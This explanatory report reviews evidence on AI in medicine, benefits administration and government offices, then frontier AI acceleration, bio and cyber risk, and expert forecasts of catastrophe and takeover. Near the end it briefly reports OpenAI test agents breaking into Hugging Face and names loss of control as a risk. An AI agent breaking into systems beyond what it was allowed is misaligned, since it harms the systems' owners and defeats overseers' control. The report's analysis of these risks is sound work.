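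Medical training does not stop doctors from trusting a wrong answer from an AI model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors each assessed 16 cases involving skin problems, with help from a model that cited its sources. The researchers did not warn them that some of the answers and citations were wrong. The doctors became more accurate overall, but they also repeated some of the model's mistakes.

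In June 2025, Microsoft published a comparison between doctors and its AI system, MAI-DxO. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) reported that the system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of 304 interactive simulations of cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. A panel of 21 American and British generalists scored 19.9%, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

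The doctors had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, so the comparison probably exaggerates the system's lead over a doctor with the usual aids. It is still good evidence that AI can solve very hard cases when the information is available on request.

Doctors in a clinic often have incomplete information because patients forget symptoms, play them down, or miss tests they can't afford. Journals choose unusual cases that were eventually solved, while many people in a waiting room have something minor or nothing at all, and a good doctor has to avoid over-investigating them. A generalist would also normally refer a very hard case to a specialist, so the system's advantage could matter most where there is no specialist. But everyone in a simulated case has already reached a doctor, so these scores don't show whether the system would help people who never do.

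Evidence from working clinics is less dramatic. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in Nairobi, with over 1,000 patient visits a day. Its first AI assistant gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* describes a later version, AI Consult, which checks the clinician's notes at key points in a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to look at a red signal before going on. The design is meant to catch serious errors without producing so many alerts that staff start to ignore them, as happened with Epic's sepsis program.

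*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by doctors who reviewed the records. When the clinics later followed up with patients, 3.8% of those in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the study did not show that the tool improved patients' health. OpenAI supplied the model and helped carry out the study.

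Penda's clinics had trained staff, electronic records and years of experience with such software. Some of the 1,000 clinics that OpenAI and the Gates Foundation hope to reach will have far fewer of these advantages, and the same tool may be less effective there.

The best evidence on health comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally examine every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI marked suspicious areas on the images and sent low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to this system or the usual double reading. Radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do. They also found 29% more cancers without raising more false alarms, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast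 cancers*.

Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the woman, so finding more is not always a benefit. The trial also counted "interval cancers", which are found between screenings, either because the radiologists missed them or because they were not yet visible. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. The researchers concluded only that AI-supported screening was not worse. News reports described the difference as a 12% reduction, but with so few cases it could be due to chance. Screening that is no worse is still valuable if it takes little more than half the reading time. The trial did not follow the women long enough to compare deaths.

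A country short of radiologists could use the saved hours to screen more women. This trial did not test that, because Sweden already invites every eligible woman. Any improvement in access elsewhere depends on whether the health service uses the saved hours to do more screening or to cut staff.

### A program that mistook cost for need

American hospitals offer some patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and easier access to appointments. Places are limited, so many hospitals have used software to identify the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm at a large teaching hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

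The program used insurance records, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost over the following year, and ranked patients by that prediction. The hospital automatically considered the top 3% for the extra help and asked doctors about others who scored above average. Cost seemed a sensible stand-in for need, since care for sick people generally costs more than care for healthy ones.

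But caring for two equally sick people can cost very different amounts. Suppose two patients each have diabetes, kidney disease and heart failure. One sees specialists regularly, and their care costs $12,000 a year. The other can't take time off work and lives far from the hospital, so they get less care, and it costs $7,000 a year. The program would rank the first patient higher, although the second may need the help more.

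Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they had more trouble getting care and doctors treated them differently. They therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic referral, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if the hospital had chosen patients by how ill they were, the Black share of those automatically referred would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

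The bias arose because the program's designers had it predict cost. It already predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so making it more accurate would not have fixed the problem. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to make it predict a mixture of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%. AI safety researchers would recognise the original fault as a form of reward hacking.

The study showed that the program passed over sicker people, but it did not track how many got worse because they didn't get the extra help.

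### Insurers, algorithms and appeals

Insurers can affect access more directly, by refusing to pay. Under prior authorisation, a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. American insurers now have to publish how often they refuse. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the figures for 2025 from the largest companies. The table covers non-urgent requests in three kinds of insurance: Medicare Advantage (private plans within the public Medicare programme for older and disabled people), privately managed Medicaid plans, and plans people buy for themselves on the federal marketplace.

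| Type of insurance | Requests denied | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Federal marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The reversal rates don't show that two thirds of all Medicare Advantage denials are mistakes, because people probably appeal when they have a strong case, and some win only because the doctor sends a missing document. The larger worry is how few people appeal. Insurers deny 120 of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage requests. If patients appealed one in ten of those denials, they would win 8 of their 12 appeals, and nobody would review the other 108 denials.

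The figures cover all prior authorisation, with or without AI, so they don't show whether AI has made refusals more common. KFF thinks AI may be one reason the typical decision now takes only about a day, which is good for patients whose requests are approved.

In the best-known lawsuit over AI denials, the families of two UnitedHealth members who had died sued the company in 2023 over nH Predict, an algorithm they say it used to cut off care in nursing homes and similar places against doctors' advice. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool, told the trade publication Becker's that the tool only helps show what care a patient may need and that the company does not use it to decide coverage.

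A judge dismissed several of the claims in February 2025 but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts with members (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Almost three years after the families sued, the court had still not established what the algorithm did. A patient who is about to lose a nursing home place can't wait that long, so a quick appeal is more useful to them than a right to sue.

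### Medicare's pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required advance approval until January 2026, when it began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there now need approval for more than a dozen procedures that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain. Six technology companies review the requests, and the government encourages them to use AI.

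The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when it does not pay a claim. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes two safeguards meant to prevent excessive denials. A human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued for the pilot's records, found that low scores for quality also reduce the companies' pay, but only by 5% to 10%. If appeals are as rare in the pilot as in Medicare Advantage, a company would usually keep its share after a wrongful denial.

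Human review does seem to increase approvals. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician had reviewed the rest, according to Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that had not passed initially. The software may have been too strict, or it may only have approved the easy cases and left the others to people, which would be a reasonable way to use it.

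No comparable figure exists for the whole pilot. EFF's records show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. For *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, Think Global Health asked the companies about denials, and those in Oklahoma and Texas referred the question to the government.

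In the first six months of Medicare's prior-authorization pilot, patients in the six states received 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). Researchers at Brown and the University of Minnesota compared health records in those states with trends in the rest of the country. The gap was largest in the first three months. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, says it can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

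It also does not show that AI caused the drop. Innovaccer, the company assigned to Ohio, told the government before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. During that period, any fall in treatment in Ohio must have come from paperwork, delay or doctors who stopped submitting requests, not from an algorithm refusing them. These causes may also explain part of the fall elsewhere.

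The delays are well documented. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although companies are supposed to reply within three. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks for approval alone. The survey was published by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the pilot, but the government also complained of backlogs or missing decisions in letters to four of the six companies. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. These accounts are good evidence of suffering but can't show how common it is.

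Both Democrats and some Republicans oppose the pilot. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 along party lines against taking up a repeal, but a Republican-led House committee had already approved a spending bill that would cut off the pilot's funding. Congress has not yet passed that bill, and the temporary law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December.

### Which patients gain and which lose

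Chatbots can bring people into care who would otherwise stay away. *Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots*, a review of studies on children and teenagers, describes a trial in which families with a chatbot were almost four times as likely as those with usual care to have an appointment for the HPV vaccine, which prevents several cancers. But fewer young gay and bisexual men started taking drugs that prevent HIV after encouragement from another chatbot than after outreach by their peers. Chatbots may work better as a replacement for leaflets than for people whom patients trust.

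Rural patients have the most to gain, but the technology reaches them less easily. In Li and colleagues' trial, the lessons raised understanding by 0.53 points in rural areas and 0.73 in cities. In an earlier pilot in mountainous regions, only 4 of 10 people could finish a consultation until the developers adapted the chatbot to weak connections. Older people gained twice as much from the lessons as younger people.

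Evidence on race is mixed. Obermeyer and colleagues found a large disadvantage for Black patients, while Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant one in ChatGPT Health. It advised too little urgency in 17.0% of answers about Black patients and 14.3% of those about white patients. But the test was too small to be reassuring, because the true difference could be anything from 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them.

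Medicare's pilot has made access depend on where a patient lives. A patient in Ohio who needs an injection for a back injury now has to wait for a company's approval, while a patient with the same injury in Indiana can usually get the injection at the doctor's next available appointment. Hospitals in Washington state have hired extra staff to handle the approval requests. Small practices would find it harder to afford extra staff, so their patients may wait longest.

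## What AI is doing to public services

Governments use automated systems to answer the public's questions, check who qualifies for a benefit and decide whom to investigate for fraud. The worst recorded harms came from fairly simple systems that enforced harsh or unlawful policies. Newer AI tools seem to save officials some time, but there is little evidence so far that claimants get quicker or more accurate decisions.

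### Where a claim can go wrong

Someone who has lost a job may first ask a government chatbot whether they can claim benefits. If it wrongly says no, they may never apply, and no refusal will appear in the records.

If they do apply, an eligibility check compares their answers with other records, such as tax data. An outdated record or a badly written rule can make an eligible person look ineligible. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of Barry v. Lyon, a case about SNAP, the main US food-aid programme. Officials had added an automated match that imposed a condition federal law did not contain.

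A risk score ranks claims by how likely they are to contain errors or fraud, and claims with high scores get a fraud flag. The flag should lead only to a closer look, but an agency may stop payments while it investigates, or treat the flag as proof. In 2013, Michigan began using a model to find fraudulent unemployment claims. The state falsely accused more than 20,000 people, and some faced fines of up to $100,000, according to *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026).

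Caseworkers may also use AI to look up rules or draft questions and letters, and an AI mistake they don't notice can end up in the decision. But offices also make many mistakes without AI. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of SNAP refusals are incorrect.

### Why most flagged claims can be honest

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. It buys a tool that catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

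| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 15% of the flagged claims are fraudulent, because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 99 to 1. A manager who hears that the tool catches 90% of fraud could easily think a flagged person is 90% likely to be guilty.

The tool is still useful for choosing which claims to check. If investigators picked 5,850 claims at random, they would find about 59 frauds instead of 900. But if the agency refused every flagged claim, it would refuse more than five honest people for each fraudster. Even if investigators cleared 95% of the honest people flagged, about 250 would lose their benefits.

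An overall error rate can also hide unfairness between groups. Suppose foreign nationals make 20,000 of the claims and are no more likely than citizens to commit fraud. If the tool wrongly flags 10% of honest foreign nationals and 3.75% of honest citizens, it flags 1,980 foreign nationals and 2,970 citizens in error. The total is still 4,950, so the agency would not notice the difference unless it measured each group separately.

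### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office stopped parents' childcare benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes because of a tiny mistake. *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (Dutch News, 2024) reports that the office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, though that figure does not show how many would otherwise have stayed. The scandal brought down the government in 2021.

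The tax office used a machine learning model, trained on past applications, to score new ones by their risk of being inaccurate. The office ran it every month from April 2013 to November 2019, according to an official answer published by the Dutch House of Representatives. The model selected applications for manual review, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The data protection authority found this use of nationality discriminatory. A Dutch government letter adds that officials also used the scores in some fraud investigations.

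But the wrongful repayment demands began about nine years before the model was introduced, and a score alone did not trigger a demand. "They were not automated decisions," a witness told a parliamentary inquiry, according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023). "Someone purposefully made that decision."

The inquiry's final report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blames all three branches of government. Parliament passed laws that made parents responsible for complicated information and removed the distinction between mistakes and fraud. Officials had a financial incentive to look for fraud even where there was none, because recovered money helped justify their budgets. Administrative courts knew how devastating the results were and failed to protect people.

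The model therefore unfairly influenced which parents officials investigated, but law and policy determined what happened to them. Under the same laws, the tax office would still have ruined people over small errors even if the model had been perfectly fair.

The committee warned it could happen again. A few months later, the data protection authority said "very little has changed" and called an algorithm for detecting student grant fraud discriminatory (Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024).

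### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover overpaid welfare. It involved no machine learning and relied heavily on "income averaging", which spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Because benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, averaging produced false debts for people with irregular work.

For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Their annual income would be A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. Averaging would make it look as if they had hidden A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight on benefits, when they had earned nothing in those fortnights.

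The Senate inquiry report *Accountability and justice* estimates that the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher figure of more than 500,000 victims.

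Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme drew heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government continued it until November 2019. The Federal Court found it unlawful late that year, and in 2020 the government reduced all debts based on averaging to zero.

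Automation made the error far more damaging, because officials could issue debts much faster than they could have checked payslips. But the faulty calculation was simple division, so a law that covered only machine learning would not have applied to Robodebt. Better AI would not have made the policy lawful either.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. Staff already looked for applications that seemed to contain errors and passed them to an investigator. Smart Check was supposed to do that first screening, according to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that examined the model's code and data. People would still investigate the flagged applications.

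The city chose a type of model whose scores people could explain, gave it 15 factors, none of them sensitive traits such as nationality, and consulted outsiders. But leaving out nationality does not guarantee fairness. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that a neutral-looking fact such as a postcode can stand in for nationality or ethnicity because it is correlated with them.

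The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* reports that the city's welfare model at first unfairly targeted migrants and men. Developers reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others, but the model unfairly targeted Dutch nationals and women instead. Amsterdam abandoned the model, and its *Researchworthiness* entry in the national algorithm register gives September 2023 as the end date.

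*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) describes a dispute over the experiment. Paul de Koning, a consultant on the project, saw it as progress towards a fairer welfare system. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, thought no technical change could remove the threat to claimants' rights.

One failure does not prove de Zwart right about every such model. Ending Smart Check did not make the process fair either, because the staff who do the screening may be biased too. But the city found the problem in testing and stopped, while the tax office had used its discriminatory model for more than six years.

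### Time saved in British offices

Three British evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot reached different conclusions about its value. Copilot is an AI assistant that drafts text, summarises documents and meetings, and searches for information inside programs such as Word and Outlook.

The largest trial gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 officials for three months in 2024. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). That is about 6% of a working day, but the trial had no comparison group to check the users' estimates against.

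*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) asked staff to record each task in a diary. It counted time as lost if they didn't use the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot. On this measure, drafting a document took 1.3 hours less with Copilot, while scheduling took 0.6 hours more. The department found no robust evidence of higher productivity, though it had collected little data on this.

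A third trial compared 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 colleagues without it. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day, after adjusting for differences such as job type and enthusiasm for AI.

| Trial | Staff with Copilot | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 | Users' estimates | 26 minutes saved a day |
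| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 | Task diaries | Savings on most tasks, no robust evidence of higher productivity |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 | Users' answers compared with non-users' | 19 minutes saved a day |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because an official can save 20 minutes without producing anything more. Some at the Department for Business and Trade spent the time on training or a lunchtime walk. The 19-minute estimate is the best of the three because of its comparison group, but it also relies on self-reports, and most of the users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues.

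People can also misjudge how much a tool helps. In their diaries, staff had reported saving time on data analysis. But when the Department for Business and Trade watched a few staff do set tasks, those with Copilot took longer to analyse data in Excel and did it worse, although they summarised reports in about 13 minutes instead of 42. Only 11 sessions took place, so these results are only a reason to treat the diaries with caution.

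None of this shows that claimants benefited. The Department for Work and Pensions runs Britain's Jobcentres, but it gave Copilot only to central office staff.

### AI tools for people who handle claims

Magesh and colleagues tested AI much closer to a benefits decision. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an official in Colorado has to ask both for more information before deciding on unemployment benefit. The team built a tool that suggested topics to follow up and drafted the questions, and randomly assigned officials to work on real past claims with or without it.

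In the test, officials without the tool did just as well and just as quickly as those who used it. Both groups' questions were much better than those in the historical records, perhaps because people took more care when they knew they were in a trial. The officials liked the tool, and without the control group, the state could have declared success by the usual standards and credited the tool with an improvement it did not cause.

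*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a trial in Los Angeles, which gave 125 caseworkers 45 difficult questions about food aid. The caseworkers worked for non-profit groups that help people apply, and did not decide claims. They got 49% right when working alone and 76% right with suggestions from a simulated chatbot that was at least 96% accurate.

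In the same trial, a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy on the easiest questions by two thirds. Caseworkers also rejected good advice, and got only 65% of hard questions right even when every suggestion was correct. The researchers set the accuracy of the suggestions artificially, but a real chatbot for these caseworkers scored 85% on the same kind of question, so its users would regularly see wrong answers.

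### Chatbots for the public

In May 2026, Britain launched GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions using only the government's published guidance. More than 10,000 people had tried it in two pilots. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, and that the chatbot answered 88% of the questions it was meant to cover. These figures suggest that, of 100 such questions, about 79 would get an accurate answer, 9 an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 no answer.

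The service also reports that 73% of users surveyed in the app found it useful and 64% were satisfied, but only 45 people answered the survey.

An independent check of the GOV.UK chatbot found errors that could cost people money. LITRG, a group that works on tax for people on low incomes, asked it about a house given to a sister (*The new GOV.UK chatbot*, 2026). The chatbot said that no capital gains tax would be due, although some people would owe it. Someone with a £33,000 pension asked whether they had to repay their winter heating payment, and it answered "No". That is right only if their other income doesn't take them over £35,000. The chatbot then suggested checking the threshold, but a person in a hurry might not read that far.

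Shorter answers may not solve this. The Open Data Institute tested general-purpose chatbots on more than 22,000 computer-generated questions about British public services. The chatbots were generally accurate but sometimes badly wrong, and they became less accurate when researchers made their answers more concise. One model gave false conditions for Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people who bring up a child whose parents have died.

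Helpline staff also make mistakes, and the published results do not compare their answers with the chatbot's. GOV.UK Chat could be a clear improvement for someone who would otherwise wait on hold or guess. But it is a poor replacement for an adviser who can see the person's file, which some pilot users wanted and the chatbot could not offer.

### Who loses access when people can't reach staff

GOV.UK Chat requires a smartphone and an account with an email address, so people without them depend on the helplines, which the government says will remain open. In the United States, a Rutgers study found that food-aid websites rarely offered a chatbot or help in Spanish.

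Senator Elizabeth Warren's office called the US Social Security Administration's helpline every hour and found waits of 100 minutes, according to Daw and colleagues. Only half of the calls reached a person.

In Missouri, nearly half of all refusals of food aid were for procedural reasons, mainly because applicants had not completed a compulsory interview, though many had tried. Daw and colleagues report that some called 10 or 20 times, and that callers gave up on 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. A federal judge ruled that the state had violated applicants' right to due process.

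Missouri's main problem was too few staff, and repeat calls made it worse. Suppose 1,000 new people call each day and staff can answer 700 calls. If 200 of the people who didn't get through try again the next day, staff then face 1,200 calls. An agency that cuts staff because it expects a chatbot to take the easy questions could start the same cycle if the chatbot takes fewer than expected.

Phone interviews can also widen access. In a Los Angeles experiment that Daw and colleagues cite, letting applicants call for an interview when it suited them raised approvals by 6%. Missouri also told applicants to call when they could, but did not have enough staff to answer the calls.

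AI can also help people keep their benefits. In *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits*, Guarino describes helping about 1,300 Californians in a single month. Recipients in California who miss a regular report can file it up to a month late and still get their benefits back, so a quick explanation of what went wrong can save them from reapplying.

### Evidence for notice, human review and appeal

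A notice tells claimants what an agency has decided or what they must do next. In California, it is often the only public explanation of a food-aid decision, according to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025). The best evidence is for timely reminders. In a Colorado experiment cited by Daw and colleagues, applicants who got text messages about their interviews were 10% more likely to complete them than those who got letters. It did not test whether a clearer explanation helps people overturn a wrong refusal.

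A letter also achieves little if the recipient can't act on it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that some people couldn't answer Robodebt's letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress.

Evidence for human review is mixed. Doctors in Medicare's Texas pilot approved many treatments that had not passed at first, but wrong suggestions misled the Los Angeles caseworkers even on easy questions. Dutch officials reviewed applications by hand and still treated small mistakes as fraud. A reviewer needs the time, information and authority to disagree with the tool. Agencies could also ask reviewers to form a judgment before seeing the tool's output, though the Los Angeles trial did not test this.

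A successful appeal may help only the person who made it. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the government continued to use it on everyone else for years. Appeals protect many more people when an agency must apply a ruling to every similar case. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, whose work Daw and colleagues discuss, found that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors. He argued that agencies should continuously monitor the quality of their decisions.

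American food-aid agencies already check random samples of cases, mainly to see whether households received the right amount. An eligible family that gave up after an hour on hold does not count as a payment error. To find such families, an agency would have to contact a sample of people who never finished applying.

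## How likely frontier harms are and how they rank against present ones

No frontier AI catastrophe has happened, so estimates of the risk depend on indirect evidence, such as how fast models are improving, what they have done on a small scale and what informed people expect. By contrast, inquiries could count the people whom Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed. The evidence that models are becoming more capable grew much stronger in 2026, but the evidence on how much harm will follow is still limited.

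### How fast frontier models are improving

The most detailed evidence on how fast AI is improving comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI helping with the research.

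"Twice as fast" is the central estimate in a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Progress that used to take a year would take 11 months at the low end of the range, six months at the central estimate and just over four months at the high end. Lorica adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not apply to messier work.

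Outsiders also can't check the main reasons for the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for the people who saw it.

An older measure also suggests that progress has sped up. METR tracks the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length first seemed to double every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Among models released in 2024 and 2025, it doubled roughly every three and a half months, which is more than tenfold growth a year.

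Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a much bolder conclusion from the Anthropic assessment. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently researchers' methods use that power. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
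2. Better methods need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power does not grow faster, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

Staff at Anthropic informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits. But such self-reports are weak evidence, as were British officials' estimates of the time Copilot saved them. The second step also depends on a guess that labour counts for half of the result. If it counted for two thirds, tripling the pace of improvement in methods would take a speed-up of about five times, not nine.

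Cotra writes that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reaches a similar date for full recursive self-improvement and notes that METR found no clear bottleneck, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear. The public evidence is good enough to take the possibility seriously, but a trend that has lasted about a year is a poor basis for a firm date.

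AI progress can speed up while the catastrophic risk from current models remains low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's policy sets a related threshold, which the company meets when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

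### Evidence on weapons, cyberattack and loss of control

Growth in AI capabilities affects some dangers more directly than others. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) distinguishes six kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Developers' safety tests mostly cover weapons, cyberattack and sudden loss of control.

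The best direct test of biological risk was reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. A model can score well on written biology questions without making a beginner competent at laboratory work. Similarly, chatbots that passed medical exams did little to help the people who consulted them.

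AI may still have given some help that the trial did not detect, because a sample of 153 can miss a moderate effect. The models also date from mid-2025, before much of the acceleration that METR measured. People with training may gain more than novices, as medical students did when they used AI for diagnosis. The result is a good reason to doubt that the models of 2025 could enable an amateur to make a bioweapon, but it is not a reason to stop testing newer ones.

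Evidence on cyber risk has become more worrying. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

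AI companies have an interest in making their models sound powerful, but Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that this discovery was new and valid (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026). Nobody has reported an attack that uses it.

The discovery also helps defenders, who can replace weak systems before an attacker finds the same flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to replace their own systems in the first half of 2027, a step that had been several years away. But they point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. The harm may depend on whether hospitals, banks and benefits offices can replace their systems before someone else makes the discovery. Many of them have old software and few security staff.

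In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident, which METR has investigated, is evidence that companies can temporarily lose control of agents, but not that agents will seek lasting power over people.

Gradual loss of control is harder to test, because no single experiment or incident would reveal it. Chin gives the example of AI causing mass unemployment, which leads to political instability and social breakdown. Economists could measure the job losses long before anyone could tell whether social breakdown would follow.

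### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of catastrophe differ partly because people are forecasting different things. In 2023, a large survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A minority with much higher estimates pulled up the mean.

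In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about catastrophic harm far smaller in scale than extinction. They also cite forecasting tournaments in which participants gave much lower probabilities to events that would kill about 800 million people.

| Who | Date | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% (median) |
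| Forecasting tournaments | 2023 to 2025 | About 800 million deaths | 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| Saeri and colleagues' panel | Late 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | September 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover, if development continues at full speed | Three years | About 50% |

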